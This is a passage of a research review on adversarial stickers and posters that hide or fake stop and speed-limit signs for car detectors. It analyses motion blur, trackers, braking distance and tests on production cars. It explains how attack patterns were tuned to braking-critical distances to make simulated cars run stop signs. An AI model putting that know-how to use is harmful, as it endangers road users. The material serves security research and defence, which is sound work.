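| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Faster R-CNN, NASNet | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| R-FCN, ResNet-101 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| SSD, MobileNet-V2 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| SSD, Inception-V2 | 11 | 14 | 15 |

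The untargeted sign had the most empty frames on the drive, but the seven other detectors found it in 102 of 105 cases, compared with 75 for the sports-ball sign and 60 for the person sign. The person pattern is harder to dismiss because three of the seven detectors missed the stop sign in at least 11 of 15 photographs.

The second part of each name in the table is the backbone, the network that turns the picture into features for the rest of the detector. In digital tests, *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* found that a shared backbone mattered more for transfer than a shared detector design. An attack on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone cut the average precision of a different detector with that backbone from 28.7 to 2.2, but that of a Faster R-CNN with another type of backbone only from 31.8 to 17.0. ShapeShifter doesn't fully fit this finding, because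 the SSD detector found most of the signs even though it had the same Inception-V2 backbone as the original detector. The digital attacks changed every pixel slightly, though, so they may transfer differently from a large printed pattern.

An altered sign may fail even against another model of the same design. Wang and colleagues took a sign that Zhao's group had made for Faster R-CNN and tested it on a version of Faster R-CNN from another software package. That version detected the sign in every frame from 4 to 40 m away, and beyond 40 m it missed the sign in about half of the frames. They suspect that differences between the two trained models caused this. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* likewise argues that older appearing attacks transfer poorly because their patterns fit one model too closely.

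An attacker would therefore need the car's own detector or a very similar one. The Georgia Tech release quotes Chen as saying that ShapeShifter had succeeded in attacking self-driving cars that use Faster R-CNN, but the group had tested a public detector on recorded video. The paper is more careful and states that many real systems probably don't use an off-the-shelf detector and have no need to recognise sports balls. A year later, Cornelius and colleagues still treated the threat to real systems as an open question. They also found that a detector could recognise a simulated stop sign from depth measurements alone. A printed pattern doesn't change the sign's octagonal outline, so a car with a good enough depth sensor might find a stop sign that its camera misses.

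## Tests at road speed and the effect of motion blur

Chen's group drove at an average of only 7 to 9 mph, well below the usual speed limit on a road with a stop sign. At higher speeds, a camera records proportionally fewer frames of every stretch of road, which shouldn't by itself change the per-frame success rate. If the rate does change, the likely causes are motion blur and vibration, which alter the frames.

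A faster car also has less time to act. If the software needs five frames to register a sign and receives 20 frames a second, the car travels 0.9 m in that time at 8 mph and 3.4 m at 30 mph.

### How far the sign smears

A camera collects light for a short time to make each frame, and the sign moves across the sensor during that exposure. Suppose the camera points straight down the road, and a point on the sign is *D* metres ahead and *X* metres to the side. The point then appears *u* = *fX*/*D* pixels from the centre of the image. As the car approaches at speed *v*, *D* shrinks and the point moves outwards at

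du/dt = fXv/D² = uv/D

pixels a second. Multiplying by the exposure time gives the length of the smear. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with the point 15 m away and 500 pixels from the centre, a 10-millisecond exposure smears it by about 4.5 pixels.

At 30 m, the same point is 250 pixels from the centre, so the smear is a quarter as long. The table also gives each smear in centimetres on the sign, for the camera in the earlier example (*f* = 1,000 pixels).

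| Distance | Pixels from centre | Exposure | Smear in the image | Smear on the sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 m | 500 | 10 ms | 4.5 pixels | 6.7 cm |
| 30 m | 250 | 10 ms | 1.1 pixels | 3.4 cm |
| 15 m | 500 | 2 ms | 0.9 pixels | 1.3 cm |
| 30 m | 250 | 2 ms | 0.2 pixels | 0.7 cm |

At 30 m, a point 500 pixels from the image centre would smear by 2.2 pixels in 10 ms, but the sign would have to be 15 m to the side to appear that far from the centre. The sign in the table is already far to the side, at 7.5 m, as it might be across a wide road. For a sign 4 m to the side, the smear of 4.5 pixels would fall to 2.4.

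Whether blur erases a pattern depends on the size of its details. If stripes repeat every *p* centimetres and the smear runs across them for *b* centimetres, the share of their contrast that survives is

|sin(πb/p)| / (πb/p)

The remaining contrast is zero when the smear length *b* equals the stripe period *p*, because every point in the image then averages one full light and dark stripe. A 6.7 cm smear therefore removes all contrast from stripes about 3.4 cm wide, but leaves 83% of the contrast of stripes 10 cm wide. Stripes that run in the same direction as the smear keep all their contrast.

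Motion blur could erase a fine pattern when the car is fast, the exposure is long, and the sign is close and well off to the side. It would do little to large rectangles like those Eykholt's group used. Blur removes little extra detail from a distant sign, because one pixel already covers 3 cm of the sign at 30 m. It also softens the sign's own lettering and outline, which could help a hiding attack even as it weakens the pattern.

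In daylight, exposures are probably too short for motion blur to matter much. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) says that a car camera usually needs an exposure under 1/500 of a second (2 ms) to avoid motion blur, though it cites a general photography guide for this. A camera may need longer exposures at dusk or at night. *TPatch* (2024) reports drives at 40 to 60 km/h in low light and estimates the blur at 0.02. If this means that each point smears by 2% of its distance from the centre, a point 500 pixels out smears by 10 pixels, over twice the worst case in the table.

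Vibration also blurs the image. When a bump tilts the camera, the whole image shifts by the same number of pixels, however far away the sign is. A tilt of 10 degrees a second, for example, would smear everything by about 1.7 pixels in 10 ms. Forward motion causes only 1.1 pixels of blur for a sign 30 m away, so a rough road could blur a distant sign more than speed does. *TPatch* reports drives on brick and asphalt in which strong vibration came in brief jolts and the car was fairly steady most of the time.

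### Zhao and colleagues at 6 and 30 km/h

Zhao and colleagues posted their paper on attacking YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN in 2018 and published it in 2019. They wanted patterns that worked from up to 25 m away, about twice the range of ShapeShifter's indoor photographs.

The hiding attack used stickers covering 20% to 25% of a stop sign. Like earlier methods, it tried to change the detector's final output, but it also disturbed the features the network computes before that output. Disturbing these features raised the average success rate against YOLO v3 from 53% to 60%, measured from straight ahead at 5 to 25 m.

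Making the simulation more realistic helped more. The detectors had been harder to fool when the sign stood outdoors on a pole, so the group computed the stickers using pictures of signs in such settings. This raised the success rate from 31% to 53% for YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% for Faster R-CNN.

For the appearing attack, the group nested one pattern inside another on a poster so that the detector would identify the whole poster as a stop sign from far away and just its centre as one from close up.

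For the road test, the researchers put a phone on top of the glove compartment and drove past the sign or poster on a sunny day, starting 25 m away. On one route they went straight past it, and on the other they turned left at a crossroads. These are the shares of frames in which the attack worked:

| Attack | Route | 6 km/h | 30 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding | Straight road | 75% | 72% |
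| Hiding | Crossroads | 64% | 60% |
| Appearing | Straight road | 63% | 76% |
| Appearing | Crossroads | 81% | 78% |

The paper's conclusion reports a success rate of "over 72%" at 30 km/h, which matches the results on the straight road but not those for the hiding attack at the crossroads.

The rates show no consistent effect of speed. Three of the four fell by 3 or 4 percentage points at the higher speed, and the fourth rose by 13. A 25 m approach at 30 km/h takes 3 seconds, or 90 frames at the phone's 30 frames a second, so a drop of 3 or 4 points amounts to three or four frames. The paper doesn't give the number of times the car made each drive.

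Several details also make this a weak test of blur. The exposure was probably short because the day was sunny. A passenger filmed towards the sign, and if they turned the phone to follow it, the sign stayed near the centre of the image, where forward motion causes the least smear. The paper also says the car "started moving" from 25 m away. If it started from rest and accelerated at 2 m/s², it needed 17 m to reach 30 km/h, so the passenger filmed most of the approach at lower speeds.

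Distance doesn't explain the hiding attack's success, at least on the straight road. In separate videos of an ordinary stop sign, taken from straight ahead, YOLO v3 found the sign in every frame from 5 to 20 m and in 93% of frames from 20 to 25 m. But the group reports no drive past an ordinary sign at 30 km/h, so it is unclear whether speed alone would make the detector miss it.

The group used a score based on consecutive frames, but not for the road test. The score was the attack's success rate over the 100 consecutive frames of a video in which it worked best, counting only distances over 10 m. The group reasoned that mostly wrong readings over those 3.3 seconds might be enough to mislead a car.

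Scoring an attack only on its best stretch of video makes it look much stronger. One reddish sticker fooled Faster R-CNN in 31% of all outdoor frames, but in 70% of the frames in its best 100-frame stretch. The videos scored this way lasted 20 seconds or more for an approach of about 24 m, so the camera moved at walking pace or slower. A car at 30 km/h goes from 25 m to 10 m from the sign in 1.8 seconds, and a camera recording 30 frames per second captures only 54 frames in that time, too few for a 100-frame stretch.

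On the road, the hiding attack worked better from far away and the appearing attack worked better from close up. This favours the hiding attack, since the early frames give a car time to brake. The appearing attack may come too late to affect a fast car. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a simulated car never stopped for Zhao's pattern in ten runs. The researchers attribute this to the pattern's short range, which they measured at about 15 m for YOLO v3, the detector it was made for. A car at 30 km/h covers that distance in 1.8 seconds.

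### Jia and colleagues add blur to the simulation

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, altered a 40 km/h speed limit sign to fool YOLO v5. They extended the usual EOT simulation with random blur, to imitate camera shake, and reduced resolution, to imitate distance. They didn't compare their patterns with ones computed without blur, so their results don't show how much the blur helped.

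In their simulation, the sign also appeared large more often than it does in a real approach, where it is small in most frames. It took up between a tenth and half of the picture's width in 80% of the simulated views, because the optimisation had trouble improving the pattern when the sign was small.

The researchers then filmed the signs from a car going 20 to 30 km/h, over the last 30 m on a sunny day:

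| Attack | Frames | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding the sign | 824 | 96.5% |
| Making a false 5 km/h sign appear | 630 | 60.5% |
| Any other wrong reading | 525 | 90.5% |
| Reading 40 as 60 | 645 | 92.9% |

The paper doesn't give the number of drives. One such approach yields 108 to 162 frames at 30 frames a second, so the 824 frames probably come from five to eight approaches and the 525 from three to five.

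These rates are hard to compare with those from slower tests, as the last one shows, so they may not mean that speed does no harm to the attack. In earlier videos, filmed from straight ahead at controlled distances, the sign was read as 60 in 54% of frames from 20 to 25 m and in only 3% from 25 to 30 m. Even if the attack had worked in every frame closer than 20 m, an average spread evenly over the 30 m would be 76%, compared with 93% in the car test.

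The pattern more likely worked better at the higher speed because more of the scored frames came from close up than because the car was moving faster. For this attack, the researchers count only frames in which the detector correctly identifies the ordinary sign, which removes many distant ones. The car may also have slowed down near the sign.

Jia and colleagues also tested a production car, an unnamed 2021 model that recognises only speed limit signs. It displayed "40" after passing an ordinary sign, but not after passing a sign altered to go undetected or one altered to produce any wrong reading. Because the display shows the result only after the car has passed, this is direct evidence that the car failed to read the sign over the whole approach, which frame counts can't provide. But they don't report how often they repeated the test or how fast the car was going, and the attack later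 failed on four other cars.

### Tests that compare several speeds

None of the published road tests separates the effect of speed from the effect of distance. Doing so would require repeated drives at each speed with the same sign, model, light and exposure, and separate success rates for each range of distances. It would also require filming an ordinary sign at the same speeds, because blur can make a detector miss that too.

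*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) compares four speeds and reports that its attacks succeeded less often as speed rose, though the car went no faster than 15 km/h (9 mph). The researchers painted signs with fluorescent ink, lit them with an ultraviolet lamp and filmed them with a Tesla's cameras. An attack succeeded if a detector found a stop sign where there was none, or if a classifier misread a real sign.

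| Model | 0 km/h | 5 km/h | 10 km/h | 15 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v3 (detector) | 98% | 96% | 91% | 83% |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 91% | 90% | 85% | 77% |
| ResNet50 (classifier) | 99% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| GoogleNet (classifier) | 100% | 93% | 87% | 83% |

The researchers attribute the decline to reflections and to the faster change in viewing angle. The angle explanation is weak because the models received one frame at a time, with no information about how quickly the angle was changing, and a slow car passes through the same angles as a fast one. The decline could also come from blur within each frame, especially as the attack works best in dim light, when exposures are longer, or from a different mix of distances. The 0 km/h column isn't a proper baseline for the other three, because a parked car doesn't film an approach.

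*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes* found no noticeable link between the car's speed and the attack's success at about 10, 20 and 30 km/h. The attack uses a flickering lamp that makes coloured stripes appear on the sign in the camera's image, and the lamp adjusts to the car's movement. Printed signs can't adjust this way, so the result may not apply to them.

The drives in *TPatch* show how a score can fall with speed even if the attack works just as well. The patch is meant to take effect only when an attacker blurs the camera image with ultrasound, so the drives are weak evidence on whether ordinary blur erases a printed pattern. The team drove from about 15 m to within 1 or 2 m of the patch at 5, 10 and 15 km/h. The success rate over the best 50 consecutive frames stayed at 96% or higher at every speed, but the rate over the best 150 frames fell at 15 km/h. At that speed, the camera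 records only about 97 frames on the whole approach, so a perfect attack would score about 65% if missing frames count as failures.

A simulator can vary speed while holding everything else constant. *AdROD* (2026) tested two versions of a defence in a simulated car that approached a stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h and processed 20 frames a second. With either version, the car stopped safely at every speed when the sign was unaltered. When the sign carried an adversarial patch, the car never missed the stop at 40 km/h with the first version, but occasionally did with the second. The second version has to track the sign over several frames before its full defence switches on, and at 40 km/h the car sometimes reached the sign before that happened.

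## Whether a car with a tracker runs the stop sign

Before a self-driving car brakes for a stop sign, its tracker normally has to link detections from several frames, and the car has to start braking while it still has room to stop. In 2023, Wang and colleagues included both tracking and braking in a test of adversarial stop signs. They filmed printed signs from 45 m to 4 m away, measured how often four detectors found them at each distance, and fed those rates into a simulated car. The most successful pattern hid the sign in 71.2% of frames, but none of the patterns made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph. When the researchers recomputed the patterns for the distances that matter for braking, violations rose by about 70 percentage points.

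### The rule for starting and deleting a track

A tracker keeps a record, called a track, of each object it follows. It predicts where the object will appear in the next frame and adds a new detection to the track if it is close enough to that position. It starts a track only after *H* consecutive frames with a detection, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes the track after *R* consecutive frames without a detection, so the track survives shorter gaps.

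Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, examined what this rule means for an attacker. (This is not the Jia group that altered the 40 km/h sign.) They used recommended settings of 0.2 seconds for *H* and 2 seconds for *R*, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames a second. One detection during those 2 seconds restarts the count, so they estimate that an attack must work in over 98% of frames to erase a tracked object. Even 98% may not be enough, because if the detector misses each frame independently with that probability, the chance of 60 misses in a row is only about 30%.

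But the 98% figure applies to objects that the car already tracks. An attacker can also keep a track from forming, which matters for road signs because every approach begins with the sign too far away to detect, and so without a track. Preventing a track can take as little as one well-placed miss in every *H* frames. With *H* = 4, a detector could find the sign in three frames out of every four and still never start a track. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) proposes an alarm for altered images that counts only attacks lasting longer than *R*. Such an alarm could overlook a pattern that kept interrupting the detections before a track formed.

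Jia and colleagues also attacked existing tracks without having to erase the object for 2 seconds. They shifted the detected box sideways for a few frames, so that the track drifted off the object. When they attacked three consecutive frames, this worked nearly every time, while attacks that only erased the box worked at most 25% of the time. They made the changes digitally in recorded driving video, so it is unclear whether a printed sign could do the same.

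### Where the car has to start braking

A car that brakes from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is *v*/2, so it travels

d = v²/2a

Braking to a stop from 30 mph (13.4 m/s) takes 15 m with hard braking at 6 m/s² and about 26 m with gentler braking at 3.4 m/s².

| Speed | Braking at 6 m/s² | Braking at 3.4 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
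| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m |

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car needs nearly twice as much room to stop at 35 mph as at 25 mph, and must register the sign when it looks about half as large. Wang and colleagues give braking distances of about 15 m at 30 mph and 20 m at 35 mph, which correspond to hard braking. The formula leaves out any delay before the brakes take hold, which adds 1.3 m for each tenth of a second at 30 mph.

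### Filming the signs and simulating the drive

For each of four detectors, Wang and colleagues chose the published attack that had worked best. They used RP2, from Eykholt's group, on YOLO v2 and the patterns from Zhao's group on YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. They used the method from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, which they call FTE, on YOLO v5 and also tried it on YOLO v3. They couldn't get the code for any of these attacks, so they recreated RP2 and FTE and printed sign images that Zhao's group had shared.

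To check the RP2 sign, they first filmed it the way Eykholt's group had. It went undetected in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet (9 m), close to the original 63.5%. They then stood the sign at the roadside and filmed along the direction of travel. YOLO v2 missed it in 42% of frames from 4 to 5 m and in only 10% from 5 to 10 m. Part of the difference is probably because the original test included the last 4 m, where a roadside sign is already out of the camera's view.

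The researchers filmed with a phone in nine distance bands, each 5 m long except for the 1 m band nearest the sign, and calculated each detection rate from at least 400 frames. They then used SVL, a simulator for self-driving software, to set up a drive on a San Francisco map at noon on a sunny day.

The simulator, rather than a detector, supplied the correct detection of the sign in each frame, and the software randomly dropped detections at the miss rate measured for that distance. If the detector had missed the sign in 60% of the filmed frames in a distance band, each simulated detection in that band had a 60% chance of being dropped. The remaining detections went to a tracker, then to a planner from Baidu Apollo, an industrial self-driving system, and finally to steering and speed controllers. The researchers ran each setting ten times from random starting positions and counted a violation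 if the car passed the stop line.

### High scores, but mostly from far away

The table shows the share of frames in which each detector found the sign, for the bands that matter most. The last column is the average miss rate over all nine bands, which Wang and colleagues use as the attack's overall success rate. They don't report this average for clean signs, but it can be calculated from their detection rates.

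| Detector and sign | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | 30–35 m | Average missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2, clean | 100% | 71% | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 90% | 76% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| YOLO v3, clean | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 12% | 7% | 44% |
| YOLO v3, Zhao's pattern | 100% | 100% | 90% | 38% | 0% | 0% | 53% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 100% | 100% | 87% | 43% | 1% | 0% | 53% |
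| YOLO v5, clean | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 89% | 52% | 26% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 48% | 4% | 41% |

The patterns for YOLO v3 and v5 reduced detection, but mainly beyond 20 m. RP2 did not reduce detection at the distances that matter. From 10 to 20 m, YOLO v2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

At 25 mph the car has to start braking about 10 m from the sign. YOLO v3 and v5 detected every altered sign in every frame taken 10 to 15 m away. At 20 frames a second, the rate Wang and colleagues use in their calculations, the car records about eight frames between 15 m and its braking point. A tracker that needs four detections in a row therefore has plenty of time to start a track.

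The margin is smaller at 30 mph, where the car has to brake at 15 m. It records about seven frames between 20 and 15 m, and YOLO v3 detected the sign with Zhao's pattern in 90% of them. If the misses are random, the chance of four consecutive detections in those frames is 86%, or about 90% if frames from 20 to 25 m are included. The researchers report that the car always had a track in time. But a car that ran the sign 10% of the time would still stop in all ten runs about a third of the time, so the lack of violations in ten runs doesn't rule out occasional ones.

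The main results also list no violations for clean signs at any of the three speeds, which seems to conflict with a later comparison in the same paper. That comparison includes only speeds at which the car never ran a clean sign, and it omits YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The detection rates may explain these omissions. At 30 mph, a car with YOLO v2 needs to register the sign by 15 m, but the detector found the clean sign in only 31% of frames from 15 to 20 m and never from farther away, so the car would often run it. It is safer to conclude that no attack caused a violation at speeds where the car could stop for a clean sign, which is close to the paper's own wording.

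### Aiming at the distances that matter

The patterns did poorly at the braking distance partly because earlier researchers, when computing them, generally drew the sizes of their simulated signs evenly from some range. On a real approach, as shown earlier, the frequency of each size *s* is proportional to 1/*s*², so small images are the most common.

With the camera from the earlier example, the car covers 4.8 m while the sign grows from 12 to 13 pixels, but only 0.3 m while it grows from 50 to 51. Wang and colleagues found much the same distribution of sizes in 30 simulated drives at 25 mph.

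They therefore drew each size with a probability proportional to 1/*s*². They also computed the pattern only for a critical range of distances. The near end is the braking distance, because hiding the sign any closer than that can't prevent a stop that has already begun. The far end is the greatest distance at which the detector finds a clean sign, because the detector misses the sign beyond that anyway.

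A narrower range also makes the attacker's task easier. In a separate simulation, the researchers compared an RP2 pattern computed for the full range of sizes with one computed only for small images. The first hid the sign in 99% of frames from 4 to 5 m, where hiding it no longer matters, but in only 1% from 15 to 20 m. The second hid it in 7% of frames from 4 to 5 m and 81% from 15 to 20 m.

The next table gives the share of simulated runs in which the car passed the stop line.

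| Detector and pattern | Speed | Original | Realistic sizes | Critical range | Both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLO v2, RP2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5, FTE | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

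The average rises from zero to 20% with realistic sizes alone, to 28% with the critical range alone, and to 72% with both. The 10% for YOLO v5 comes from an extra version that also penalised sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. Without that penalty, the car stopped every time.

Slower cars were harder to fool because they can start braking closer to the sign, where the patterns remained weak. Even with both changes, YOLO v5 missed the sign in only 4% of frames taken from 10 to 15 m away.

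In the RP2 results, the average miss rate was a poor guide to violations. Realistic sizes raised it only from 71.2% to 74.2%, but violations went from none to nine runs out of ten. Violations increased even though the pattern became weaker at 4 to 5 m, where YOLO v2 missed 4% of frames instead of 42%. Farther away, misses rose from 24% to 51% at 10 to 15 m and from 65% to 99% at 15 to 20 m.

Range also matters for appearing attacks. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a simulated car ignored Zhao's short-range pattern but stopped in all ten runs for the paper's own poster. In filmed tests, YOLO v3 detected that poster from as far as 30 m away.

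### Other trackers and gentler braking

Wang and colleagues repeated the test for FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with three pairs of tracker settings and two braking rates. The settings came from Apollo, from the open-source driving system Autoware.AI, and from a research paper on tracking.

| Tracker settings | Braking | Original pattern | Both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo (*H* = 4, *R* = 6) | 3.4 m/s² | 20% | 100% |
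| Apollo (*H* = 4, *R* = 6) | 6 m/s² | 0% | 100% |
| Autoware.AI (*H* = 3, *R* = 5) | 3.4 m/s² | 50% | 100% |
| Autoware.AI (*H* = 3, *R* = 5) | 6 m/s² | 0% | 90% |
| Research paper (*H* = 4, *R* = 40) | 3.4 m/s² | 40% | 100% |
| Research paper (*H* = 4, *R* = 40) | 6 m/s² | 0% | 100% |

The improved pattern worked almost every time, even against the tracker that keeps a sign for 40 frames. At 20 frames a second and 35 mph, a car covers 31 m in that time, so a track formed early in the approach would probably last until the car had to brake. The pattern succeeded because it kept a track from forming. YOLO v5 missed the sign in at least 93% of frames in every distance band from 20 m outwards, so four detections in a row were very unlikely.

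The original pattern caused some violations with gentle braking but none with hard braking, so the earlier result of zero depends on hard braking. The differences between the trackers probably mean little. Keeping a track for 40 frames rather than 6 should only help the car, yet the longer setting led to violations in two more runs, out of ten runs per setting.

The gentle-braking results also don't match the formula. A car doing 35 mph needs 36 m to stop at 3.4 m/s², but YOLO v5 never found the original altered sign from beyond 35 m. The car should therefore have passed the line in every run, but it stopped in five to eight out of ten. Either it braked harder than 3.4 m/s² or it had more room than the formula assumes. It would also have had trouble with a clean sign, which the detector found in only 25% of frames from 35 to 40 m. The researchers give no clean-sign results for these settings,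 so the pattern may not have caused some of the violations.

Some published hiding attacks can still be harmful when the car has a tracker. Wang and colleagues also tested a printed T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian, and the original version led to a collision in 47% of simulated runs. Recomputing the pattern for the critical distances raised the collision rate to 82%. They don't report how often the car hit a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt.

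### Random misses and runs of misses

The simulation treats each frame as independent. On a real road, neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so a detector that misses a sign in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. Because the tracker counts consecutive frames, these runs of misses can change whether the car stops, even if the overall miss rate stays the same.

At 30 mph, the detector missed the improved pattern for YOLO v5 in 47% of frames from 15 to 20 m, the last band before the braking point. If misses are random, then with seven frames and *H* = 4, a track has about a 19% chance of forming in that band. The car should therefore fail to stop in about 81% of runs, and the simulation gave 80%.

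Suppose the seven frames contain three misses and four detections. Only four of the 35 possible orders put all the detections together, so if the order is random, a track forms 11% of the time. But detection usually improves as the car gets closer, so the three misses may well come first. A track would then form every time, just before the braking point. In that case, dropping frames at random makes the attack look much stronger than it would be on the road.

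It can also make an attack look weaker. Suppose the car already tracks a sign and the detector misses it in half of the frames. If the misses are random, any given stretch of six frames has a 1 in 64 chance of containing no detection, so a tracker with *R* = 6 will usually keep the sign for a while. If the misses come in long runs, it will soon delete the track. Some causes of misses, such as low sun, could affect a whole approach. A detector that finds a sign in half of all frames might find it in every frame on one day and in none on the next, and the simulation would never include either case.

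At 30 frames a second, 400 frames last about 13 seconds, so if one continuous video covered each 5 m band, the phone moved at well below walking pace. The footage would then also contain little of the motion blur or vibration of a car at 30 mph.

No real car drove up to a junction in this study either. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, a poster by Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022), had planned tests on a research chassis the size of a real vehicle, but the 2023 paper reports none. Wang and colleagues write that the feasibility of the attacks on real driving systems "remains unclear". More recent work on trackers hasn't settled this. *Adversarial Tracking* (Wu, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attacked four trackers by digitally altering simulated video, and measured tracking accuracy, not whether a car stopped.

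Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (2026), in *RACF*, drove a small laboratory car on an indoor course. The car braked once it had detected a stop sign enough times and was close enough to it. After the car had detected the sign steadily, the researchers overlaid a patch on the sign for a set time. A printed sign can't reproduce this timing. They counted a late stop as a failure.

| Time with patch | Frames without a detection | Failed stops |
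| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 s | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 s | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 s | 48–58 | 100% |

When the patch covered only 30% or 60% of the sign, the detector still found the sign now and then, and the car braked in time in every trial. This supports the idea that a long unbroken gap in detection does more harm than scattered misses. But the patch reliably caused such gaps only when it covered at least 90% of the sign, far more than a few stickers would cover.

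## Production cars driven past altered signs

Researchers can't inspect the sign-recognition software in a production car, but they can drive the car past an altered sign and see whether it registers the sign. Each drive gives one result for the car's whole approach to the sign, so researchers don't have to guess how a tracker or a voting rule would combine the frames. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues reported what they believed was the first successful attack of this kind. About 40% of the altered speed limit signs they printed fooled the car. Wang and colleagues later tried three published hiding attacks on four cars, and the attacks failed in nearly all combinations of attack and car.

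### Speed limit signs on a desert test track

Morgulis and colleagues worked at Harman International, which makes car electronics. They chose speed limit signs because most commercial systems at the time recognised only those. They knew nothing about the model in the car, so they trained their own classifiers on German signs, computed patterns for those classifiers, and hoped that some would also work on the car.

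Morgulis and colleagues adapted Sitawarin and colleagues' method in two main ways. They drew 32 new simulated views at every optimisation step, or 96,000 over 3,000 steps, whereas Sitawarin's group had fixed its set of views before the optimisation began. They also restricted the pattern to shades of grey, so that an altered sign would look worn or sun-damaged.

The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the patterns to work on the car, so printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been an expensive way to find them. Instead, they showed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed the screen from 7 to 15 m away at various angles, and ran the photographs through a classifier that they hadn't used to compute the patterns. The car's own system would have been a better test, but it worked only while the car was moving. They kept about 100 designs that the classifier misclassified in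 more than 90% of the views in which it recognized the clean sign, then chose by hand which of these to print.

They set up the printed signs and some clean ones around a test track in the Negev desert in Israel. They drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h (19 to 43 mph), in different positions in the lane and over several hours of changing daylight. To see what the car had recognised, they recorded messages from its CAN bus, the network that links a car's electronic units.

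The car reacted to altered signs in four ways. The table shows how Morgulis and colleagues scored each reaction and how it would score under the usual rule for a hiding attack.

| Reaction | Morgulis and colleagues | Hiding attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the real limit | attack failed | attack failed |
| Reads the attacker's limit | attack worked | attack worked |
| Doesn't react | attack failed | attack worked |
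| Freezes for about a minute | attack worked | attack worked |

The researchers counted a missing reaction as a failed attack because they considered it reasonable for a car to ignore a suspicious sign. This is debatable even for a speed limit, since a car that ignores a new limit may keep to the old one, and it would be plainly wrong for a stop sign. The car therefore failed to read at least 40% of the printed signs correctly.

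The freezes surprised the researchers, who couldn't find the cause without access to the software. At 50 km/h a car travels more than 800 m in a minute, so a freeze could also make it miss genuine signs farther along the road. But the paper reports no results for the clean signs on the track, so it's unclear whether the system sometimes froze without an attack. The wrong readings are stronger evidence of the attack's effect, because a car is unlikely to misread a sign as the attacker's chosen limit by accident.

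Like Sitawarin and colleagues' road test, this one used only signs that had already done well in a selection test, so a typical pattern would probably do much worse than 40%. This matters to someone estimating average risk, but less to an attacker who can test signs on the right model of car and needs only one that works.

The altered signs that fooled the car did so on almost every lap, although the speed, the light and the car's position varied. Success therefore seems to have depended mostly on the sign. If motion blur or a few degrees of viewing angle had decided the outcome, results for the same sign would have varied from lap to lap. The drives covered only one unnamed car, and a different model might have read all of the signs correctly.

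### Four cars and 30 combinations

Wang and colleagues objected that earlier tests of commercial systems had each used a single model of car, sometimes an unidentified one. Their study, posted in 2024 and presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, covered four models from some of the best-selling car brands in the United States. They tested stop signs and speed limit signs.

The researchers chose the hiding attacks most likely to work on an unknown system. Only three published methods, RP2, FTE and the one from Zhao's group, had hidden physical signs from models other than those used to compute the patterns. The 2023 simulations used the same three. The researchers computed patterns with each method for two source models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gives six combinations for each sign-recognition function in a car. The study has 30 combinations in all, which means five functions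 across the four cars, so most of the cars must have been tested on only one type of sign.

For each combination, the researchers drove towards the sign three times at 5 mph, starting about 50 m away. The attack worked in all three runs for two combinations, both involving the stop-sign function of the same car, and failed in every run for the other 28. The attacks therefore worked in 6 of 90 runs, or about 7%.

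The results varied widely between cars, which these averages don't show. Two of the six combinations worked every time on the vulnerable stop-sign function. Wang and colleagues point out that this function was easier to fool with borrowed patterns than academic models are. None of the six combinations worked on the other four functions. FTE had fooled one production car in 2022 but didn't fool any of these four.

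An attacker who puts a pattern on a public stop sign can't choose which cars will drive past. Most of the tested cars would have registered a sign with these patterns, but one popular model might have missed it every time. If that model is common, a pattern that fails to fool most cars could still be dangerous at a busy junction.

Readers can't find out which model it was. Wang and colleagues tested four models but added a fifth to the list in their conference slides to conceal the identity of the others. They also told the companies what they found. Hiding the model's identity protects drivers of the vulnerable car from copycat attacks, but it prevents other researchers from repeating the test on the same model or checking whether a software update has fixed the problem.

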